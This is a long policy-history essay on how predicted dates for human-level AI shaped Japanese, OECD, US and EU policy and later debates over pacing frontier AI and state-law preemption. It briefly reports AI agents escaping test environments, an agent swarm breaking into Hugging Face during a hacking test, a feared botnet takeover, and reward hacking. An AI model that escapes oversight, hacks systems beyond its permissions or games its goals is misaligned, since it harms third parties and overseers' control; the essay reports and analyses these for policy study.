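The handout for the ministers, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, mentions neither 2045 nor the singularity, so a minister could support the proposal without having heard of Kurzweil. Its models are existing privacy and security guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and agrees on common standards.

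### The draft guidelines of 2017

After the Takamatsu meeting, the 2016 conference put research principles and guidelines first among the future tasks in its final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) ("Impacts and risks of AI networking"). A successor body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, then wrote a full text, the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017). Murai, Matsuo and two other members of the 2015 group took part, as did representatives of Google, Microsoft and IBM. The table compares the draft with the two earlier lists.

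| Subject | Study group's examples, 2015 | Takamatsu proposal, 2016 | Draft guidelines, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People have final control | Ensure that people can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Security | Withstand attacks on networks and sensors | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Ensure that privacy is safe | Consider users and third parties | Consider users and third parties |
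| Risk analysis | Analyse and manage risks | No separate principle | In the comments on several principles |
| Transparency | None | Ensure that people can explain and verify behaviour | Pay attention to both |
| Safety | None, apart from Asimov's laws | Avoid danger to life and body | Avoid harm to life, body and property |
| Ethics | None | Respect dignity and autonomy | Respect dignity and autonomy |
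| User assistance | None | Support users and give them choices | Support users and give them choices |
| Accountability | None | Be accountable to users and others | Make efforts to be accountable |
| Collaboration | None | None | Pay attention to how AI systems work together |

The list of principles grew, but the demand for human control weakened. In 2015 people were to have the final say, but by 2017 developers only had to "pay attention" to controllability. The comments on that principle allow "other trustworthy AI systems" to supervise in place of people. Developers should check that someone can monitor a system, shut it down or disconnect it, but only as far as the technology permits.

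The drafters described the guidelines as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". They reasoned that AI was still developing, and they wanted to avoid an excessive burden on developers. They also promised to keep reviewing the text as the technology changed. This flexibility suits an uncertain future, but the guidelines set no penalty for developers who ignored the nine principles.

By this stage the text no longer mentioned 2045. According to a footnote, the definition of AI applies mainly to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, but could also cover AGI systems if they change their own outputs or programs by learning or other means. The drafters expected rapid progress but did not need to say when AGI would arrive.

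The scope of the guidelines is further evidence that the singularity was not the drafters' main concern. The guidelines cover AI that developers connect to networks, but exempt work in closed settings such as laboratories and secure test environments. An intelligence explosion might well begin in a laboratory, before anyone released the AI, so drafters who expected one soon would probably not have exempted laboratories. However, they gave academic freedom as one reason for the exemption.

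### From the G7 to the OECD

The G7 recognised Japan's role when its ministers met in Turin in September 2017. An annex to their declaration, quoted by Tsuchiya, describes later events as building on the debate that began in Takamatsu and names the Japanese guidelines as an example. The following month, the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a conference on AI in Paris. The 2017 drafters had written their text as a basis for discussion at both the G7 and the OECD, so Japan took its ideas to the organisation that later agreed the international principles.

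The OECD adopted its five AI Principles, also non-binding, in May 2019. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. All except inclusive growth have obvious counterparts among Japan's nine principles, and the philosophy behind Japan's list already included shared benefits.

The resemblance is weak evidence that the OECD copied Japan. Other groups were writing similar lists, including the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which published its Asilomar principles in 2017. Japan had also modelled its proposal partly on the OECD's older guidelines. Japan demonstrably helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda, but showing that it shaped their wording would require comparing successive OECD drafts with the comments each country submitted.

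The case that the 2045 date influenced the OECD principles is even weaker. The date appears in the terms of reference of early 2015 and in the interim report of 2016, but not in the Takamatsu handout or the 2017 draft. Any influence it had on the OECD must have come through the people and projects it helped to get started.

### Would the principles have come without 2045?

The 2015 group gave several other reasons to act, starting with deep learning, a method by which computers learn for themselves which features of their data matter. The group called it AI's biggest breakthrough in fifty years and pointed to its success in a 2012 image-recognition contest. Such recent results were a good reason to expect more capable machines soon, whether or not the singularity arrived in 2045.

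Another influence was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which set out short-term and long-term research priorities for making AI reliable and beneficial. The group recommended it as a guide to the technology needed to make principles effective. Two years later, the 2017 draft's comments on control cite the institute's research priorities on how to check a system before use. They also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, on "reward hacking", in which an AI formally achieves its assigned goal but defeats the developer's purpose.

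The open letter has some connection to the singularity debate. Elon Musk signed it, and the 2015 group quoted his guess that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The letter could therefore have brought concern about superhuman machines into the ministry even without Kurzweil's date of 2045.

In its report, the group wrote much more about foreign competition than about the singularity. Google bought seven robotics companies in 2013 and paid 400 million dollars for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, while Japan's government projects in the field typically received less than 2 billion yen a year each. The group feared that a poor response would do lasting damage to Japan's economy. It also warned that countries too cautious about ethics would have fewer real cases to learn from and would fall behind in writing ethical codes. Competition can thus explain both why Japan wanted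 to write international principles early and why it kept them voluntary.

Somebody would almost certainly have written AI principles even without the 2045 date. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence already had an ethics committee in 2015. Shiba describes two American initiatives, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, whose founders also said they wanted AI to benefit society. Google, Microsoft and other companies formed the Partnership in September 2016, too late to influence Takamatsu, but it shows that interest in common standards was not limited to Japan.

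It is less clear that Japan would have been ready to propose principles when it hosted the G7 in April 2016 without the talk of 2045. If that talk led officials to start in February 2015 instead of a year or two later, it may have determined which country proposed principles first. But officials could have started as late as September 2015 and still had a proposal ready, since the study group finished its work in about four months and the 2016 conference did the preparatory work for Takaichi in less than three.

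The date had even less influence on the content of the principles. A bank that uses software to assess loans has to think about privacy, security, transparency and accountability even if nobody ever builds a superhuman machine. The 2045 date probably helped the ministry justify a study of the distant future and interest people in it, and it may have brought the work forward by some months. Officials' notes from late 2014, when they were deciding whether to set up the group, would be the best evidence of how much the date mattered.

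## Why governments take up dated predictions

Japanese officials used the year 2045 to interest people in a study, then left it out of their proposal to the G7. Political scientists and sociologists have two explanations for why a date might enter official work and then either stay or disappear. Neither was meant for AI, but four cases from Washington and Brussels allow a rough test of both.

### Deadlines and promises

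For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments consider some ideas while others wait for years. He interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three things develop largely separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists are working on, and the political situation, such as who has just won an election. Occasionally the three come together and a proposal can get through for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. The proposal is often older than the problem it ends up solving, because its supporters have kept it ready while waiting for a problem to attach it to.

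On this account, a predicted date works as a deadline. A minister can put off responding to the fact that machines are getting more capable, since that has been true for seventy years, but a prediction for 2027 is harder to leave to a successor. If dates work this way, they should appear when somebody wants attention for a proposal, and they can disappear once the proposal has support. Japan's use of 2045 fits this pattern fairly well.

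In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise about technology turns into a requirement once people share it. Engineers say that a technology is coming, and funders give them money on the strength of that promise. The engineers then have to deliver, competitors have to keep up, and anyone who would rather ignore the technology has to explain why. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed the sociology of expectations, the field that studies such promises, in 2006.

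A standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, which predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers planned around it because they expected their rivals to do the same, and this helped make it come true. That expectation was enough reason to plan around the forecast, even for a company that wasn't sure it was right.

A date for human-level AI could spread in the same way. Suppose a chief executive predicts human-level AI within two years. A government that doubts the prediction might still pay for more computing because it thinks a rival government believes it. The executive can then cite that spending as a sign that serious people accept the date. Borup and colleagues also discuss the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that people at a short distance from research are often more certain about it than the researchers, who see what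 goes wrong in the laboratory. Politicians who rely on briefings are at about that distance from AI research.

Under Kingdon's explanation, officials can use a date once and drop it, but under van Lente's, the date should be hard to drop because people have built plans around it.

Governments may also have responded to products more than to predicted dates. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a review of the evidence by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a count of mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world. Mentions rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Legislators could try ChatGPT themselves and see that something had changed without a forecast. The influence of a predicted date should therefore be judged by what it added to governments' other reasons for acting.

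### The White House in 2016

The Obama administration used a distant date to keep general AI out of current policy. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on machine learning, which drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments. From this work, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016.

In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within twenty years. The council wrote that general AI was at least decades away and called this the consensus of private-sector experts. But a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now". The year 2030 was only fourteen years away, so at least some experts disagreed with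 the consensus. The footnote also cites Herbert Simon's failed chess prediction as a warning against optimism, though such failures are not evidence that later dates were more accurate.

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety and to fund research on longer-term problems.

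This argument is stronger than it may now seem, because a government that learns to test self-driving cars also learns something about testing more capable machines. But it holds only if general AI is far off. Some policies, such as an international agreement to limit the development of superintelligence, make sense only if superintelligence is coming, and these take the longest to arrange. If an agreement takes ten years to negotiate and superintelligence might arrive in fourteen, negotiations have to start within four. The council could leave such policies out because it expected superintelligence to arrive after the period it was planning for.

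Although the predicted date was distant, the council still wanted the government to monitor AI research around the world for early warning of important changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worried about superintelligence for years, but its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the White House had backed research into longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The distant date made superintelligence a matter for research funding rather than regulation, so the institute's supporters could still work on it.

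The twenty-year forecast runs until 2036 and could still prove right, but "very unlikely" is harder to defend than it was. Even the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious experts imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, and it would be odd to ignore that chance when planning now.

### How "a few decades" left the European Parliament's resolution

Members of the European Parliament removed a rough date from their 2017 resolution on robots, and the resolution lost very little. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft for the Legal Affairs Committee, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), dated 31 May. One of its recitals, the paragraphs that give reasons for the demands, raised the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". According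 to the recital, if people did not prepare, they might lose control of their creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

Members proposed changes that October. One amendment replaced the reference to a few decades with "a long-term perspective" but kept the warning about control. It is listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a record of her work on the resolution, which suggests that Delvaux herself was willing to drop the date. Another amendment in Parltrack's records kept the few decades but moved the danger to "some future point".

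In January 2017 the committee went further than either when it tabled the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which reduced the recital to a single possibility.

| Version | When AI could surpass people | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 | "Within the space of a few decades" | Loss of control, and perhaps of the ability to survive |
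| Amendment 62, October 2016 | Within a few decades | A challenge at "some future point", if nobody monitors AI closely |
| Amendment 64, October 2016 | "In a long-term perspective" | Loss of control |
| Committee's report, January 2017 | "In the long-term" | Nothing stated |
| Adopted resolution, February 2017 | "In the long-term" | Nothing stated |

The full Parliament kept the committee's wording in its final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017), which passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary. The date lasted longer in the press, and on 12 January 2017 Euronews (2017) still reported that the report raised the question of whether AI could overtake human intelligence "within the next few decades".

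These documents show what members changed but not why. The other changes suggest they were removing speculation in general. Delvaux's draft had promised "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and mentioned the possibility of self-aware robots, and the committee cut both. It also added several warnings against stifling innovation. A prediction about the survival of the species would have looked strange next to those warnings, and may also have lost votes.

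The committee still added two paragraphs to its report. One called it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and the other asked for research into AI's possible long-term risks. Members evidently thought they could ask for both without saying when machines would overtake people.

The date had never had much to do with the main demands, because even in the draft the law was meant for a nearer future than the one in the warning. The Parliament can't propose EU law itself, so it asked the European Commission for a directive on civil liability, the rules on who pays when a robot injures someone or damages property. Delvaux had written in the same draft that liability was the right place to start given how far the technology had come. A study by the Parliament's policy department described the aim as anticipating developments foreseeable over the medium term,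 which the resolution put at 10 to 15 years.

This is close to what Kingdon would expect. A legal affairs committee had a proposal about liability, and the draft's opening made it sound urgent by mentioning Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and possible human extinction. Members could drop the most dramatic part once the proposal had enough support. They kept a more ordinary reason for hurrying, that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were already considering their own rules. If Europe waited, it might have to accept standards set by others.

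### Von der Leyen's "next year"

In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", which is about 24 years earlier (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and von der Leyen wanted more freedom to change the plan. She said that 90 per cent of the current budget had been allocated from the start, and that the flexible part was worth less than 4 per cent. She argued that the next budget had to respond faster because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of it. She made the same argument about floods, storms and heatwaves, for which she had no predicted dates.

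Von der Leyen's conclusion follows from the surprise. If expectations can move by 24 years in about five, it is unwise to fix nearly all spending seven years ahead, even if "next year" also turns out to be wrong. The failure of the old forecast was also a reason to trust the new one less. Later in the speech, she proposed a fund that would invest in AI among other industries. A near date could have influenced the size of that fund, but she did not mention one there.

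#### The scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission, under freedom-of-information rules, what the claim was based on. The Commission eventually supplied statements by three company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) describes the request and the letter that followed.

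On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. The letter had 73 signatories at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. In the part of the letter reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the signatories call the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe its sources as marketing statements driven by profit and ideology. They argue that a Commission president who repeats such statements without checking them damages Europe's reputation for reliable science and helps to inflate a speculative bubble. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also wanted the Commission to have independent scientific advice, partly because it both regulates and buys AI.

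Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argued more broadly in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission had already built company heads' speculation into its plans. They quoted its AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also pointed to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity.

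This is the best evidence in the four cases for van Lente's account, because an expectation appears in a plan that other people will spend money to fulfil. It is still only suggestive, since a government could want more data centres because its companies use AI today or to avoid depending on American ones. Some of the costs that Shrishak and Birhane list have even less to do with the date. For example, the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen gave her speech.

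#### The defence

Von der Leyen's defenders could point out that she said "approach", not "match". They could argue that she was updating an old expectation based on what people close to the technology were telling her, and that a budget speech isn't the place to define a test. The Commission gave a similar reply, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

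The claim in that reply is much easier to support than the one in the speech. The dates in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, which are independent of company heads, had also moved closer, and von der Leyen could have cited them to reach the same conclusion about the budget. But the latest survey then available gave 2047, far later than 2026. Her two dates probably differ so much partly because she or her staff switched from something like the researchers' forecast to that of the company heads.

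The speech may also have presented a possible date as an expected one. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. If this was among the statements the Commission relied on, the speech repeated the year without the uncertainty, as MacKenzie's point about distance from the laboratory would lead us to expect.

The critics were right about the sources, and the Commission never showed that it had checked them against independent evidence. The critics had a weaker case when they called the statement inaccurate. AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad when they published their letter, which is hard to do without something that at least resembles reasoning.

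#### How the claim looks in December 2026

The year in which von der Leyen predicted AI would "approach human reasoning" is almost over. The best systems now perform nearly as well as skilled people on well-defined problems, and in some cases better. Someone defending her prediction could cite plenty of evidence.

But most researchers in the Cybernews poll did not say that AGI already existed, and progress on messier workplace tasks seems slower. If "human reasoning" means the ability to handle whatever comes up in a job, the prediction looks premature. The statement includes no test to decide between these readings, so it can't be clearly proved wrong. That makes it a poor basis for deciding how much to spend, though it suits a speech.

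Von der Leyen continued to rely on company heads after the controversy. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she told the European Parliament in September 2026 that the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted "to pace the frontier", and that if the people developing the technology were clear, "then we should be too". The executives' financial interest is less obvious here, because slowing down could cost them money, though it could also protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. She also had better evidence, since she could cite incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

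This time, von der Leyen warned that models under development would soon give adversaries powerful hacking tools, but she gave no year for human-level AI. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) lists her plans, which include a meeting with the leading AI companies and joint work with Canada and Britain on model testing and early warning. In a message to the Adopt AI Summit 2026, reported in Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026), she said that the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt, not the technology. Officials can prepare for these problems without deciding whether AI will reach human reasoning in 2026 or 2050.

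### *AI 2027* in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the clearest case of a senior American official who said he had read the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on his podcast in May 2025. Vance came on the podcast later that month and told Douthat that he had read the paper but hadn't heard the interview.

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also suggested that the pope was better placed than the government to provide moral leadership on AI. He did not endorse 2027, and he played down the prospect of mass unemployment, arguing that new technology usually makes workers more productive.

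Two months later, the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan aimed to remove regulation and keep the United States ahead of China, but it also called for government testing of advanced models for national security risks. The order of events alone might suggest that *AI 2027* influenced the plan, since *AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China and models that endanger both.

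The timing counts against this. President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, and Vance argued against heavy regulation at a summit in Paris in February. *AI 2027* came out in April, so the main direction of the policy was set before Vance could have read the scenario. The scenario could have influenced the testing, but governments had been testing models for such risks since 2023. The approach of 2027 did not persuade the president either. He was still dismissing warnings about AI safety in September 2026, according to Business Standard.

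Kingdon's account explains this fairly easily. *AI 2027* gave a senior official a vivid problem with a deadline, and proposals for slowing AI down already existed. But the political situation was unfavorable, because the administration had promised less regulation and its supporters included many technology investors.

Van Lente's account explains Vance's answer about a pause. Vance only needed to think that China would keep going to feel that America had to as well, whether or not he accepted 2027 or any other year. That requirement can persist even if every predicted date proves wrong, because each side can still point to the other as a reason to continue.

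### What the date did in each case

The dates ranged from one year ahead to several decades, and officials used them in quite different ways.

| Case | Predicted time | What the date did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | More than 20 years away | Justified leaving superintelligence out of current policy | Stayed in the published report |
| European Parliament, 2016–17 | "A few decades" | Added urgency to proposals on liability | Committee removed it |
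| Von der Leyen, 2025 | "Next year" | Illustrated the need for a flexible budget | Spokesperson weakened it after criticism |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2027 | Reached the vice president | No clear effect on policy |

In both European cases, one could delete the date and keep the proposal. Liability rules and flexible budgets had supporters for other reasons, and the date mainly helped to get them considered, which favours Kingdon's account. The sociology of expectations better explains the pressure to keep up with rivals, which shows in the Parliament's fear of foreign standards, the Commission's AI plans and Vance's worry about China. But that pressure doesn't depend much on a particular year in any of these cases.

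Public documents provide only limited evidence for testing either theory. Officials tend to publish the reasons they expect others to accept, so a date could have mattered more in private than it does on paper. It could also have mattered less, if a speechwriter wanted a striking example. The most convincing evidence would be an official who gave up a favoured policy because of a forecast, and none of the four cases includes one.

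Only the White House's argument would have been hard to make without its predicted date. Without "at least decades", the council would have had to prepare for superintelligence or explain why it was not preparing. A distant date is also easier for a government to adopt because it requires no action, while acting on a near date takes a proposal, a majority and usually some money.

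## How the same date supports opposite policies

Two people can both expect machines to match human intelligence by 2030 and still want opposite laws. One may want governments to slow AI companies down while they can, and the other may want to repeal any rule that could help China get there first. Every argument from a date to a policy also needs a premise about what a law would do. People often leave that premise out, although it usually determines which policy the argument supports.

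### Slow down, because the date is near

The case for slowing AI development has three premises:

1. AI that people can't control may arrive within a few years.
2. At the current pace, nobody will know how to control it by then.
3. A slowdown would give people time to learn, because rival companies and countries would slow down too.

The conclusion is that governments should slow the most advanced AI development now.

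The most famous call for a slowdown included no predicted date for AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), thousands of people asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't do so quickly. They argued that AI was already becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that the laboratories were in a race nobody controlled. One signatory was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has spent years arguing that AGI is not close.

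For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 of the early signatories and heard back from 37. Most of those who replied did not expect the catastrophe described in parts of the letter, and almost none expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Several signatories wanted to get regulators' attention, and others wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful. The sample is small and comes from a student project without peer review, but it is enough to show that signing the letter did not imply belief in an early date.

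By July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research" but gives no year. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to do so.

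A much weaker premise about dates is enough to support that request. If the chance of losing control of AI within five years is only one in twenty, a pause this year looks hard to justify, but working out how to pause is still worthwhile. This may explain why some people signed despite serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

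In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

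This forecast is more useful than a date for the singularity because it describes an event people would recognise and a period short enough to check. He still left the probability open by writing "could".

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

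The date therefore matters more in his argument than in either letter. A slowdown is most useful when models resemble the later, dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Someone who misjudges the date could slow down too early to learn much, or too late to use what they learn.

The argument also fails if the slowdown is too short. In November, Anthropic promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on improving future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that models will reach a critical level of ability six generations after full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and a full year would take 26 generations. These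 figures overstate the delay, since older models can continue the research during each wait. Anthropic does describe the wait as a small first step and an experiment, and Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits.

#### Hinton's year

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, made the clearest use of a shrinking timeline in a closed-door briefing to members of Congress in September 2026. He estimated that Congress had perhaps a year left in which to act, and little longer, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He recalled that forecasts used to put superintelligence 30 or 50 years away, then 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in only a few years.

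Hinton was right about the direction, but AI Impacts' latest survey still put high-level machine intelligence 18 years away. That is more than "a few", so he was relying on the researchers with the earliest dates. He also needed another step to get from a few years to one. If superintelligence is three years away and a law takes two years to write and bring into force, Congress has one year to start. If superintelligence is 18 years away, Congress has 16 years.

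Senator Bernie Sanders invited both parties to the briefing he hosted, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) ("'Godfather of AI' Hinton: without safeguards, control may be lost within a year") reports that the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species should be taken seriously. This argument from probability doesn't need an early date. He had asked the Senate to fast-track a bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

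### Win the race, because the date is near

People who want to speed AI up can start from the same date:

1. AGI may be near, and the country that builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.
2. China would not stop if the United States slowed down.
3. Regulation slows American developers.

They conclude that the government should support AI companies and limit the rules on them.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but its recommendation did not include a year. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak because there is no agreed test for AGI, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb could tell whether it had exploded. The original project was also a government programme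 under military control. Someone could accept the commission's view of the race and still want more state control of AI companies, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

The main test of that premise has been a long fight over state AI laws. Several states have passed such laws, and supporters of preemption want federal law to override them.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | What happened |
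|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | A budget provision tying $500 million to states' restraint in regulating AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | A ban attached to the annual defence bill | House Republican leaders gave up on that bill |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and threatening their broadband money | Governors and members of both parties objected |
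| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress to override burdensome state laws | Congress had passed no such law by December |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill freezing state rules on AI development for three years | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | Privacy campaigners disputed the commission's authority |

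The people behind these attempts talked mostly about China and the cost of following fifty sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) quotes President Trump's warning that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for his executive order. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then his AI adviser, used similar words about the March framework. They did not name a year for AGI in any of these statements.

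Supporters of preempting state AI laws didn't need a predicted date for AGI. A government that wants its companies to sell more chips and software than China's has the same reason to dislike a patchwork of state rules even if AGI never arrives. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out wrong, and he continued to support preemption.

Near dates were more useful to those who opposed stopping states from regulating AI. In June 2025, when Republicans were proposing a ten-year ban on state regulation, Amodei objected in the *New York Times* that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. On 1 December 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, made a similar objection to the three-year freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a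 lifetime in AI." The rapid growth in METR's time horizons supports his point. If AGI is decades away, a three-year freeze would do little harm, but if AGI is due in 2027, the freeze could cover the whole period in which states might have prepared.

The claim that state rules slow frontier AI development is also doubtful. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, argued that conflicting rules are hardest on smaller businesses, citing laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do it. That is a good reason for a national standard, but it has little to do with whether OpenAI or Google can stay ahead of Chinese laboratories.

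### Whether rivals would stop

Amodei and the people who want to win the race reach different conclusions, but both think authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause partly for this reason. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate their pace and then seek an agreement with China, while continuing to restrict China's supply of chips.

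A country can slow down alone as long as it is ahead. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and drop to half speed while the Chinese companies continue at the same pace. The American lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 24 months. In that time the American companies make twelve months of progress, which gives them twelve extra months to work on safety. A sharper or gentler slowdown would also give them twelve extra months. Amodei's "extra year or two" therefore requires a lead of one or two years, or an agreement.

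If Chinese companies make some of their progress by copying American models, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants stronger protection against such copying. That would preserve the American lead when there is no slowdown, but it would also remove one way an American slowdown could spread to China.

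Neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Its reaction is understandable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate while restricting its chips. Still, the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so they can apparently cooperate on some risks while competing.

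An earlier predicted date for AGI doesn't settle whether rivals would stop developing it. It leaves less time to negotiate and makes the prize look closer, but it could also make the American and Chinese governments more afraid of an accident. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 has reason to start talks immediately if they trust China to keep an agreement, and reason to build faster if they don't.

### Regulate present uses, because the date is distant or unknown

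People who doubt the early dates have their own argument for regulation:

1. AGI is far off, or nobody can say when it will come.
2. AI already harms people in particular uses, and rules for those uses can reduce the harm.
3. As AI changes, governments will have time to correct the rules.

Governments should therefore regulate what people do with AI today, not a machine that nobody has built.

The fullest version is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. In their account, a laboratory can invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes can kill.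 They cite a widely used hospital program that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases.

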